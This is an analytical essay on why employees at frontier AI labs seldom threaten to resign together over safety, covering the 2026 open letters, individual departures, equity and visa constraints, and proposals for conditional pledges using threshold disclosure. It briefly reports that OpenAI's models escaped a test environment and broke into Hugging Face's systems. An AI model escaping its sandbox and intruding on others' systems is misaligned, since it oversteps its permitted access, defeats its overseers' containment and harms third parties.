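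Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said of the signers, "It is their company. They could just stop" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signers had already written that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, so a lab that stopped might only hand the lead to a less careful one. That is a good reason to ask a government for help, but it doesn't explain why employees couldn't also ask their own companies for something, such as a promise to slow down if the other labs did. A simpler explanation is that many didn't want a slowdown yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

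Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. The headcounts came from LinkedIn, which listed 10,473 employees at OpenAI. If OpenAI had about 4,500, its share was closer to 8%. The letter committed Anthropic's employees to nothing and had their chief executive's name on it, but about nine in ten had not signed. Some may have disagreed with it, and others may not have got round to signing. The organisers also seem to have concentrated on senior people.

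Some signatories would be hard for the labs to replace. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the team that trains the base models behind Anthropic's Claude, signed and wrote that having the ability to slow down seemed prudent. If 50 people in jobs like his had announced that they would stop work under a stated condition, their companies would have had to take the threat seriously.

Several signers saw the letter as a first step towards coordination. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that slowing down would become possible once people at all the labs, in China as well as America, could see that the rest agreed. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, also said he had signed to help establish common knowledge. The public list made it common knowledge, at least among the American labs, that many employees wanted the option of slowing down. It gave almost no indication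 of how many would ever refuse to work.

### What came after the July letter

Three weeks later OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and Fortune (2026) reported that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than any it had released. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing ahead at all costs "absurd". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that other lab leaders were asking governments and rivals to restrain the whole field. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the letter, resigned with a public warning. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on AI models that exceed human capabilities, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said policymakers had "echoed" the signers' concerns.

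It would be easy to credit the letter with much of this, but several of the likelier causes came before it:

- On 2 June the White House issued an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. In September ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the government to publish it.
- On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development.
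- On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Altman said this had forced OpenAI to pause some training.

The break-in alone could explain both the August pause and many of the July signatures, because everyone in the industry had read about it. The letter also made no demands of OpenAI, so the pause can't have been a concession to the signers.

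The letter's influence on politicians is harder to rule out. Congressman Ted Lieu linked it to a proposed bill on an AI kill switch. One reader of Mowshowitz's article, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said public signals like this give policymakers cover to act, because they know they can't judge the technology themselves. Another reader doubted the letter would matter, since open letters from employees work when they put pressure on management. Neither reader had evidence about this case. Better evidence would be a legislator's account of changing position because of the letter, or a bill whose drafts changed after the letter appeared.

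### Threats, numbers and the price of giving in

| Campaign | Demand | Signers and share of staff | Joint threat to leave | Management's response | Later outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Maven, 2018 | End the contract; never build technology for war | About 4,000 (5%) | No, but at least 12 resigned | Gave up the contract and published limits | Contract lapsed in 2019; limits deleted in 2025 |
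| OpenAI letter, 2023 | Bring back Altman; replace the board | 747 (97%) | Yes | Executives supported it; the board gave in | Altman still in charge three years later |
| We Will Not Be Divided, February 2026 | Refuse the Pentagon's terms | About 800 at Google (0.4%) and 100 at OpenAI (2%) | No | OpenAI made a deal with stated limits | Google signed a deal in April |
| Google letter, April 2026 | Reject all classified work | Over 600 (0.3%) | No | Signed the same day and defended the deal | A few resignations and a union drive |
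| OpenAI political donations, 2026 | Distance the company from a super PAC | Unknown | No public one | Distanced itself | President dropped a further donation |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US support for tools to slow AI research | 1,134 on the first day (2% to 10% by lab) | No | Two companies endorsed it | Some politicians took up the subject |

The only campaign with an explicit threat to leave won nearly everything it asked for, but it is a single case. Google's staff in 2018 and OpenAI's in 2026 got results without a public threat, so a threat isn't always necessary, at least when the company can easily meet the demand.

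The share of staff who took part seems to be an imperfect guide to whether a campaign succeeded. Campaigns with 97% and 5% of staff won, and those with well under 1% of Google's staff lost. But a campaign with 5% of Google DeepMind's staff lost in 2024, and OpenAI's staff appear to have swayed Brockman without signing up a large part of the company. Management's attitude can also produce a high share, as it probably did in part at OpenAI in 2023.

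The explanation that best fits the record is that campaigns were more likely to succeed when management had less to lose by agreeing. In 2023, OpenAI's executives wanted Altman back. Project Maven earned Google little, and Brockman's donations earned OpenAI nothing. The two 2026 campaigns that asked companies to turn down the Pentagon failed, and agreeing to them would have been expensive. The July letter is a weak test of this explanation because two of the companies wanted it to succeed.

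Even this explanation relies somewhat on hindsight, because it is easy to judge a concession's cost after seeing whether the company made it. If Google had kept Maven, people would now cite the $250 million a year that its sales staff hoped for as evidence that the protest was bound to fail.

Separating the explanations would require a case in which many hard-to-replace employees credibly threatened to leave over something their executives badly wanted to do. The Czech doctors did roughly this to their government and won, but no frontier lab's staff has publicly tried it.

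## Why safety concerns have rarely produced coordinated exits

Employees of frontier labs have left over safety, sometimes in quick succession, and several have said publicly that AI might kill everyone. But as of December 2026, no group of them has publicly threatened to leave together unless their company changed course on safety. A group might have made such a threat without the public learning of it, as James Comey's threat to resign stayed private for three years.

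The earliest case, and the closest to a coordinated exit, came in late 2020 and early 2021, when Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI. Seven former employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The New Voice of Ukraine (2026), in *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*, reports that they left because they thought OpenAI's leaders put commercial growth above safety. They apparently made no public demand first. Amodei said in a 2024 interview that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own, a view that gives little reason to issue an ultimatum.

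The OpenAI departures of 2024 were more scattered. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, resigned in April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. In May, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the team studying how to control AI much smarter than people, resigned within hours of each other. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that about half of the company's 30 or so long-term safety researchers had left. He described them as giving up individually, without coordination.

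In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left with a letter that warned "the world is in peril" but gave no specific reason for leaving. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its plans for advertising. Sofia Liguori, who had signed the April letter at Google, resigned in October. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) contrasted her with a "wave" of researchers who had quit because they feared AI might turn on humanity.

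Jacob Coxon, the best known of that wave, left Anthropic in September after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right about how seriously staff took the danger. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But he also thought the company was "trying its best", Axios reported, and he stayed. A good explanation of why collective resignation threats are rare has to account for people like Hubinger, who are worried but haven't left.

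### Shares and visas

Staff may stay because they would lose unvested shares by resigning. If so, they should sign letters that cost them nothing but avoid resigning, and those who do resign should have little left to vest. Staff have signed letters far more often than they have resigned, but we would expect that under nearly every other explanation too. Coxon doesn't fit the second prediction. *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) says he had been at Anthropic for only four months. If nothing vested in the first year, he would have forfeited his whole grant ten weeks before the stock market listing. However, someone hired that late would have received far fewer shares than an early employee, so he may have given up less than average.

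Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reproduces his post from a CNN report on engineers' leverage. Nobody has offered him that trade, and if he meant what he wrote, he presumably didn't think that resigning alone would improve the odds by anything like 1%. A joint threat might, but he would need several hundred colleagues to join him.

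The average stake also overstates how strongly equity holds the most valuable employees. Maria Curi reports in Fried and Mills's newsletter *AI's rebellion phase* (2026) that elite researchers have favourable vesting schedules, so the people with the most leverage may lose less by leaving than their total pay suggests. A better test will come as Anthropic's shares vest and staff become free to sell them. If equity has been holding back people who want to leave over safety, more of them should leave then.

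Visas don't always stop employees from signing a resignation threat. In 2023, 97% of OpenAI's staff signed one, and many of them must have been foreign nationals. But Microsoft was offering them jobs and could have filed their new visa applications. Visas probably deter people more when no other employer has offered to hire them.

### Promises not to criticise

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or reveal that they had made the promise, and its paperwork allowed it to cancel their vested shares if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose about 85% of his family's net worth. After Vox published the terms, OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares.

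*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) describes a clause in Google DeepMind's employment contract that bars staff from sharing negative opinions about the lab for life. Liguori looked into other frontier labs' contracts and found none as strict. She had always been ready for Google to fire her, but told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that the risk of a lawsuit was different, though she still spoke out. In early November, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised it. Google had already changed new hires' contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), but researchers wanted it to change existing contracts too, which it was looking into by December.

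Non-disparagement clauses probably affect coordination indirectly, because people who leave over safety and keep quiet about it can't encourage anyone else to follow. The clauses mainly limit what people say after they leave, whereas staff have to make a joint threat while they still work there. After OpenAI released most former employees from these clauses in May 2024, several criticised the company more freely, but people continued to leave one by one rather than threatening to resign together.

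### Which decision would be worth leaving over

Hitzig objected to advertising, Liguori to military work, and Coxon to the race to build AI that improves itself, while Sharma named no decision, so no single concession would have kept all four.

People who share Coxon's fear don't agree on a remedy either. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. Some insiders thought the companies could still learn to control their most advanced models, while others wanted them to stop training new ones. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies, but an Anthropic spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

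Some of the same disagreement appears in how people talk about a "slowdown." Altman endorsed slowing down in September, then explained that he didn't mean stopping. Dan Selsam, who works on making OpenAI's models more capable, thought that merely pacing development more carefully would not limit the long-term risk enough. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports both statements. Selsam might consider a demand to slow down too weak to be worth threatening to quit over, but a demand to stop would lose the support of everyone who thinks the problem is fixable.

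Staff probably need to agree on a specific decision before they will threaten to leave together, but agreement alone is not enough. In the dispute over Google's Pentagon contract, more than 600 employees knew exactly what they wanted the company to refuse, yet they made no joint threat to resign, and Alex Turner and Liguori formally resigned four months apart.

In most months at a frontier lab, the danger seems to grow gradually. Each model is somewhat more capable than the last, and each safety test somewhat harder to trust, so perhaps no single step seems worth a job. But there have been abrupt events as well. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks. Such a pledge gives employees an almost ready-made red line, and everyone could see that Anthropic had dropped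 it. Then, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. No public joint threat to resign followed either event.

The companies' response to the break-in may help explain why safety concerns have rarely led to coordinated exits. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that OpenAI paused some of its training and that Anthropic took similar steps while it investigated incidents of its own. It is much harder for staff to organise against a chief executive who has done part of what they wanted and promises to look into the rest than against one who refuses to do anything.

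### Staying to do some good

Coxon thought Anthropic's staff stayed in the race because they believed that no rival would act as responsibly, and that Anthropic therefore had the best chance of working out how to build superintelligence safely. By this reasoning, a careful researcher who leaves makes everyone less safe. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, gave a less flattering account, in which companies keep building because they face commercial pressure and fear "less responsible" competitors.

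If people stay because they think they can do more good inside, they would be likely to leave when they lose their influence, as Liguori did. She asked to discuss Google's cloud contract with Israel at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then shared articles about it internally and helped send the April letter. The day after Google announced its Pentagon deal, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday until she resigned. Coxon said he resigned partly out of hopelessness.

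An employee with several million dollars of unvested shares also has a financial reason to believe that staying does good. An outsider can't easily tell whether the employee holds that belief out of conviction or financial interest, and for many people it's probably some of both.

Safety researchers who are useful inside a company can still threaten to leave, but the threat is awkward because they would be withholding the work they most want the company to do. If managers refuse their demands, the researchers must either back down or leave and make the models less safe. Engineers who train the models are in a better position, because managers want that work at least as much as the engineers do.

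This weakness helps explain why OpenAI kept releasing models in 2024 after losing the leaders of its main long-term safety team. It explains events in 2026 less well, because concern has spread beyond the safety teams. Coxon researched model training, and Selsam researches capabilities. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote just before Coxon's announcement that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. According to Marks, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

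Staff who fear that rivals would gain have reason to ask for restraint on all the labs at once, as the July letter did. In September, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, raised the same concern about rival countries, saying that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Coxon disagreed with Anthropic's leaders mainly over whether the two governments could ever negotiate a way out. But fear of rivals doesn't explain why nobody has threatened to leave unless their lab adopts a measure that would barely slow it down, such as publishing the results of an outside test before each release.

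### Fear that everyone already knows about

Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. He also told the BBC that people still at Anthropic were frightened, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). If coordinated exits were rare mainly because people hid their fear, exposing it should have started a cascade, as in Kuran's account of revolutions.

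Coxon's post came close to testing whether openly shared concern would lead to coordinated exits. It had more than 170 million views within ten days, and dozens of people in the industry publicly supported what he said. Others resigned separately that autumn, but the post and the support for it produced no public threat to leave together. Researchers' fear was never very well hidden. One who had recently left an AI company told CNN that anyone who spent a few hours among AI researchers would realise that many were "really pretty worried".

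Colleagues couldn't learn from the replies to Coxon who would resign, over what, or how many others would have to resign first. Hubinger was frank enough to give a probability of extinction, but colleagues couldn't infer from it what would make him leave, because a person can believe that AI might kill everyone and still think quitting would be pointless.

Employers can also make it harder for employees to find out who shares their concerns. Liguori says Google deleted links she posted in internal channels when they contained the word "genocide", citing a rule against aggressive language. On 1 October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi took this as a signal about how much dissent the company would tolerate. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they would give someone collecting names for a pledge about an unreleased model reason to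 be nervous.

### Nowhere to go together

The two groups that left or nearly left together both had somewhere to go. Anthropic's founders had their own company, and OpenAI's staff in 2023 had Microsoft's offer. The people who left OpenAI in 2024 had no shared destination. Leike joined Anthropic, Sutskever started a company, and Kokotajlo founded a small forecasting group. Coxon, when asked whether he would start a company, said he had no idea what he was doing next. Similarly, the study of group departures in China found that dissatisfied groups tended to scatter.

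The lack of a shared destination fits the record better than the other explanations, although there are only two joint cases to judge by. It is also hard to fix, because few employers other than frontier labs could hire hundreds of AI researchers at anything like their present pay. Engineers who think their lab is building something too dangerous could carry out their threat by moving to a rival, but they would then be helping to build the same thing there.

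Most of these obstacles were absent in November 2023:

| | OpenAI, November 2023 | Safety disputes since then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares | Signing might rescue their value | Resigning forfeits whatever has not vested |
| Demand | Bring back the previous chief executive | Adopt some new restraint, which staff have yet to agree on |
| Trigger | One announcement on a Friday | A long series of models, incidents and policy changes |
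| Next employer | Microsoft, for everyone | A separate search for each person |
| Fear of helping rivals | Small, if the team moved together | Large, if one lab slows down alone |
| Senior executives | Signed the letter | Often share the worry but keep building |

In November 2023, OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to resign after the board fired Sam Altman. Agreement was easy because they were asking for a return to the status quo. Every signer knew what the company had been like before the firing, so nobody had to negotiate the details. People who want a lab to stop at some level of capability have to decide which level, who measures it and what happens next.

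Money clearly mattered too, since the kind of shares that now discourage people from resigning gave them a reason to sign in 2023. But even if a donor promised to replace every share that safety protesters forfeited, the protesters would still have to agree on a demand and find somewhere to work. Equity therefore seems to be an additional obstacle rather than the main reason that joint threats are missing.

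### Leverage when AI does more of the research

The employees who talked to CNN in September thought they were running out of time. One researcher expected self-improving AI to "substantially reduce staff's bargaining power", because a lab could replace many of them with models that did the job as well. L(k), the loss if k people leave, would then shrink until managers could ignore almost any threat.

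AI already does a large share of the labs' work. Fortune (2026) reported that by June, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. In September, Anthropic said that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development. OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work by mid-August, according to Fortune (2026).

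OpenAI might still be unable to manage without three quarters of its researchers. The company said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. By March 2028 it hopes to have a system that can set its own research questions. Until it has one, people have to decide what the agents should do and notice when they have done it badly.

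Suppose 100 engineers each direct an equal number of agents, and 60 resign. If the remaining 40 can't supervise any more agents than they do now, the lab loses 60% of its research, including the agents' part. If each can supervise two and a half times as many, the lab loses nothing. The same walkout could therefore ruin one lab and leave another unharmed, even if AI does the same share of the work at both. And as long as agents still need close direction, an engineer who produces eight times as much code as she used to may be a bigger loss than before.

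The labs still treat their best people as scarce. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind worries so much about attrition that it hasn't had layoffs in years. New staff are also hard to train when the models they are learning about may be obsolete before the training ends. Liguori thinks these companies "cannot afford strikes" because their systems need continuous maintenance.

No one knows how long this will last. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted in February 2026 that each frontier lab's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI. DeepMind employees who want a union told Steinhorn that they should organise now, before companies can claim that researchers are replaceable.

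Employees' leverage might rise for a while and then fall quickly as AI agents go from needing expert direction to needing very little. A chief executive who foresees this could make a concession in 2027 and withdraw it in 2029, when the employees who won it no longer have much to withhold. Companies can also withdraw concessions without replacing employees with AI, as Google did when it deleted its promises on weapons seven years after the Maven protest.

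### The case for leaving one at a time

Employees may not have needed a joint threat. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign helped expose OpenAI's exit terms, and the company dropped them within days of the news. Google backed down over its lifetime clause only a few weeks after Liguori's campaign. Soon after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman and Musk agreed to his proposal to put independent watchdogs inside AI companies.

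Staff who stayed can also claim results. OpenAI's researchers and other employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with state legislators. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an auditing bill in California. Curi concludes that some researchers have become nearly as influential as Altman or Amodei in setting the terms of the debate.

People who leave and people who stay can also help each other. Coxon's resignation gave journalists a story, and Hubinger and Marks then made the story hard to dismiss because they still worked at Anthropic and had little to gain by agreeing with him. If all three had resigned together, the company would have lost two senior people who were willing to contradict it in public.

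It is less clear how much of the change these people caused. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company ultimately bases its policy positions on what it sees in its own technology. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives were also responding to political backlash and the safety incidents. In June, three months before Coxon left, Anthropic had already called for a coordinated way to pause, so he can't have given Amodei the idea.

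Most of these victories also required little of the companies. OpenAI and Google made concessions on contract terms that had embarrassed them, and supporting a bill is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. Google kept the military contracts that Liguori had resigned over. In late November, after the essays and endorsements, employees with direct knowledge of the unreleased models told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

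Former employees who wanted the freedom to criticise OpenAI or Google have largely won it. People who want the labs to stop training stronger models have so far got only a public debate about the pace of development, and Altman has said that progress will continue to be rapid.

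## Proposals for conditional pledges to quit or stop work

Employees who wait for a crisis before they organise have only a few days to agree on a demand, count their supporters and find new jobs. A conditional pledge could let them do much of this in advance. Two proposals for such pledges appeared in 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum used by many people who work on AI safety. Neither seems to have led to a working pledge by December.

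### A pause at seven labs

In May, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* set out a plan for researchers at all the leading labs to stop work at the same time. Each signer would promise to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier lab signed too. The plan does not specify K or N. Signers would not have to resign. They could take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research.

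The mirror life moratorium partly inspired the idea. The organisers would begin by surveying lab employees on whether they would publicly sign any version of the pledge, and if not, why not. If enough people favoured one version, the organisers would build a secure website where signers gave their real names and proved where they worked. The site would keep the names secret until every lab reached N. Meanwhile, it would publish anonymised running totals for each company, such as 27 at organisation A and 98 at organisation B, so signers could anticipate a stoppage and prepare for it.

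The author listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Researchers at the two Chinese companies might face consequences well beyond losing a job, and including them would make the quorum much harder to reach. If each of the other five labs had a 70% chance of reaching N and each Chinese lab had a 10% chance, all independently, the chance that all seven succeed would be below 0.2%, compared with about 17% for the five alone. In reality, success at one lab would encourage the others, but the least willing lab could still prevent the quorum from being met.

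The May pledge takes effect once enough people sign, whatever the company does, so managers could only try to prevent the stoppage by discouraging people from signing. The pledge's main purpose was to slow the AI race for a few months and show governments how worried researchers were. To gain leverage over a particular decision, the signers would have to add a demand.

### A resignation agreement at one company

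The later proposal begins with a researcher who joins a company because of its safety promises and tells her new boss that she will quit if the company starts racing. The company then breaks its promises. Her threat alone is unlikely to change anything, and if she stays, her next threat will be less convincing. Under the proposal, employees would sign a shared agreement to resign if the company crosses set red lines, and would make sure that managers know about it. If each employee had a slightly different red line, managers couldn't tell how many people would leave over any one decision.

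A third party would collect the signatures in confidence and tell the employer only how many there were. It might also judge whether the company had crossed a line, although the author admitted that this could move the argument from the company to the judge. A careful company might welcome the agreement, since a high count would show that its staff were willing to risk a lot for safety. Outsiders might doubt a company's claim to be a safety company if none of its staff had signed.

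One reader concluded from the discussion that organising lab employees was less valuable than expected, because few people would give up so much unvested stock.

### Other versions and attempts

Some people want similar promises from companies or unions. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes protesters who ask chief executives to commit to pausing if all the others do, and expresses doubt that such a hedged demand can draw large crowds. *Unions for AI safety* suggests strikes or slowdowns at several AI companies at once.

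The closest thing to a real attempt at a frontier lab was Alex Turner's campaign against Google's Pentagon contract. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) reports that several senior employees signalled they would take a stand with Google's chief executive if Jeff Dean did. Each had a threshold of one person, but that person had to be Dean. Dean apparently never took a stand, so the others never had to act.

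Organisers could use a ready-made website for conditional commitments, Spartacus.app. According to Spartacus' *An online platform to solve collective action and coordination problems*, users commit anonymously, and their names appear only if the campaign reaches its goal. Jordan Braunstein, the founder, reported in 2026 that small trials had rarely reached their thresholds and that the most valuable uses tended to arise during short periods that outsiders couldn't predict. He has since turned to AI safety, and nine organisations signed non-binding letters of intent to try the site if it found funding. None of them represents frontier lab employees, and the site had only enough money left for eight to ten weeks.

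### How threshold disclosure works

Threshold disclosure keeps names secret until enough people have come forward. Callisto, an American non-profit, uses it to help survivors of sexual assault who are afraid to be the only accuser. A survivor writes an encrypted account and identifies the attacker by something like a phone number or social media address. Nobody else can read the account until another user identifies the same person.

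*Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) explains the method using a straight line. Suppose the key that unlocks the accounts is the number 7, and the system uses the line y = 7 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. The first account contains the point (1, 10) and the second contains (2, 13). Lines through (1, 10) can cross the axis anywhere, so one point reveals nothing about the key. Two points determine the line, and therefore the key. A parabola takes three points to determine, and a more complex curve can take 60, so the same method could lock a pledge until 60 engineers had signed.

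After a match, outside lawyers read the accounts and contact each survivor separately. Callisto's staff never hold a key that opens the accounts, so they can't hand over readable copies even if a court orders it. Attorney-client privilege is meant to protect what the lawyers learn. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026) report that the survivors then decide at each stage whether to go further, including whether to meet each other.

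*Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun et al., 2018) cites a finding that sexual assault survivors who visited Callisto's site were five times as likely to report the crime as those who didn't. But visitors were probably more inclined to report it in the first place.

Callisto requires only two matching accounts, which would be far too few for people accusing their employer. Arun and colleagues therefore designed a system in which each person chooses how large the group must be before the system releases her name, perhaps 50 or 500. If three people choose 2, 3 and 5, the system releases no names. If a fourth then chooses 3, it releases the names of everyone except the person who chose 5.

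Such a system could save the walkout that stopped after one engineer because nobody had a threshold of 1. If all 100 engineers entered their thresholds honestly, the system would release all 100 names, since each engineer would be willing to act with the other 99.

#### When secrecy is worth the trouble

Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, worked out when secret signing attracts people who wouldn't sign an open letter. In one example, the harm from being named falls steadily from 1, for someone who signs almost alone, to 0 when everyone signs. A fifth of the group will sign regardless, and the secret version publishes the names only if 70% sign.

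Suppose an undecided employee considers every level of support from 20% to 100% equally likely. Signing an open letter would do her an average harm of 0.40, so she signs only if speaking out is worth more than that to her. The secret version exposes her only if support reaches 70%, and the average harm is then 0.15. Checking that the system is trustworthy also takes effort equal to 0.06 on the same scale, but the quorum is reached only 37.5% of the time. Speaking out must therefore be worth an extra 0.06/0.375, or 0.16, when the quorum is reached. The total is 0.31, so someone who values speaking out at 0.35 would sign secretly but not openly. If the checking took more than about 0.094, the open letter would have the lower threshold for signing.

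Secrecy doesn't help if the committed fifth is already enough to meet the quorum, or if a large group is no safer than a small one. In Cashman's model, it also can't create a movement without a committed core, because no undecided person would then expect the quorum to be met.

Cashman's signers have nothing more to do once their names appear, but people who have pledged to resign must still do it. A secret list doesn't reduce what they lose by resigning.

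### Choosing the terms

| Condition | When signers must act | What managers can do | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quorum alone | As soon as enough people sign | Discourage people from signing | The company can't prevent the stoppage by changing course |
| Red line alone | When the company crosses the line | Stay behind the line | A signer may have to leave alone |
| Both | When the company crosses the line after enough people have signed | Stay behind the line, or cross it before the quorum is full | The company has a reason to act early |

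A pledge to quit or stop work probably has the most leverage if it takes effect only when a quorum has signed and the company crosses a specified red line. The quorum protects signers from acting alone, and managers can keep the signers by not crossing the red line.

Pausing work costs an employee much less than quitting. The engineer with 48,000 stock units, described earlier, would forfeit about $2.5 million by resigning after 18 months. If she instead took three months' unpaid leave and vesting stopped only during that time, she would miss 3,000 units, worth about $249,000 at the same price. But if managers refused the leave and dismissed her for taking it, she would lose as much as if she had resigned. A pause also worries managers less, because they know when it will end.

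A pledge at one company is easier to organise and suits a modest demand, such as an outside test before release. A demand for a long halt makes more sense when staff at several labs make it together.

A law firm could keep the list of people who sign a pledge, but deciding whether a model had passed a test would take technical knowledge and access to company documents. The pledge could name three people to judge breaches, give them 14 days to decide, and let them treat the company's refusal to provide documents as a breach. Otherwise, the company could avoid a ruling by withholding evidence.

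Signers' circumstances change, so they need some way to withdraw. The May proposal suggested that people should at least revoke their pledges when they leave the lab where they signed. Callisto's users can delete an entry before a match. Organisers of a pledge could similarly let people withdraw freely until the quorum is reached, and ask each signer to confirm privately before publishing the names. If they expect one in ten to drop out when asked to confirm, they need 67 signatures to be left with 60. Cashman recommends a similar margin to allow for people who sign in bad faith and publicly disown the statement as soon as it appears.

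A pledge with no expiry date can remain in force after the workforce has changed. Because the labs grow quickly, organisers could set the quorum as a percentage of staff and ask everyone to sign again each year.

Donors could more easily afford to support a pause in work than resignations. If 300 signers each earned $400,000 a year, replacing three months of their salaries would cost $30 million. Replacing the unvested stock of 300 average Anthropic employees, at about $16 million each, would cost $4.8 billion.

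The proposal for a resignation agreement suggests that non-profits could hire people whose visas depend on their jobs, because some non-profits are exempt from the annual limit on new H-1B visas. But someone who already holds an H-1B usually doesn't count against the limit again, so the main difficulty is finding a new sponsor within 60 days of leaving. The jobs would also have to be real, and a small non-profit could ruin itself by hiring dozens of researchers at once.

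### A red line in two forms

Suppose employees want outside experts to test powerful models before release. A loose version of the red line might be:

> We will resign if the company releases a dangerous model without adequate outside testing.

The company could decide that the model wasn't dangerous, or pay a friendly consultant to examine it for an afternoon. It could also give the model to 10,000 customers and call this a preview instead of a release.

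A stricter version might be:

> We will resign within ten working days if the company gives anyone outside its staff access to a model trained with more computing power than any model it had released by 1 January 2027, unless one of three named testers has had access to that model for at least 30 days and published its findings.

This pledge is harder to evade, but managers could still get around it in several ways. They could use better training methods to make a more capable model with slightly less computing power. They could keep the model inside the company and use it to automate AI research, which is what many of the signers fear most. They could even release the model after the testers had published an alarming report, since the pledge requires the testers only to publish a report, not to approve the release.

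Employees could close these gaps by writing pledges that cover internal use, measure capability as well as computing power, and require the testers' approval. But each addition may mean fewer people sign. Mowshowitz noted the same trade-off between what a letter can say and who will sign it in the July letter on pacing AI.

A pledge that defines its red line by referring to the company's own policy is risky, because the company can delete that part of the policy, as Anthropic did with the promise to pause described in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. The pledge should therefore include the rule's full text, so that the company can't change the signers' condition by editing its website.

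Turner prepared exact wording in case Google's chief executive asked Dean what it would take to keep him. If Dean replied only that Google shouldn't sign a bad deal, Turner expected the company to produce a bad deal that looked better. His draft therefore required human control over each use of force, and a neutral auditor to check it. He also included some less important provisions that Google could negotiate away.

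### Objections and replies

Employers could retaliate if they learned who had signed. Even a check that looks harmless can reveal a signer's identity, and the May proposal identified no risk-free way to verify a work email address. Nearly a quarter of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day withheld their names, although it did not commit them to anything. Someone could also set up a fake pledge to collect names and leak them.

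Arun and colleagues reduce this risk by dividing the secret among several independent organisations, so that no one is exposed even if half of them are compromised. They also suggest registering people long before they have anything to report, so that signing up doesn't look suspicious. A staff association could help with this early registration, since a lab's managers are unlikely to.

Managers could still test the system by sending in false signers. People accused of assault often enter their own details in Callisto, according to Arrieta and Crivellini Eger, so its lawyers check each account before putting survivors in touch. Pledge organisers could verify that every signer is an employee, but an employee loyal to management would pass. Signers may have some legal protection, depending on what they demand, but it would not restore their secrecy if the list leaked.

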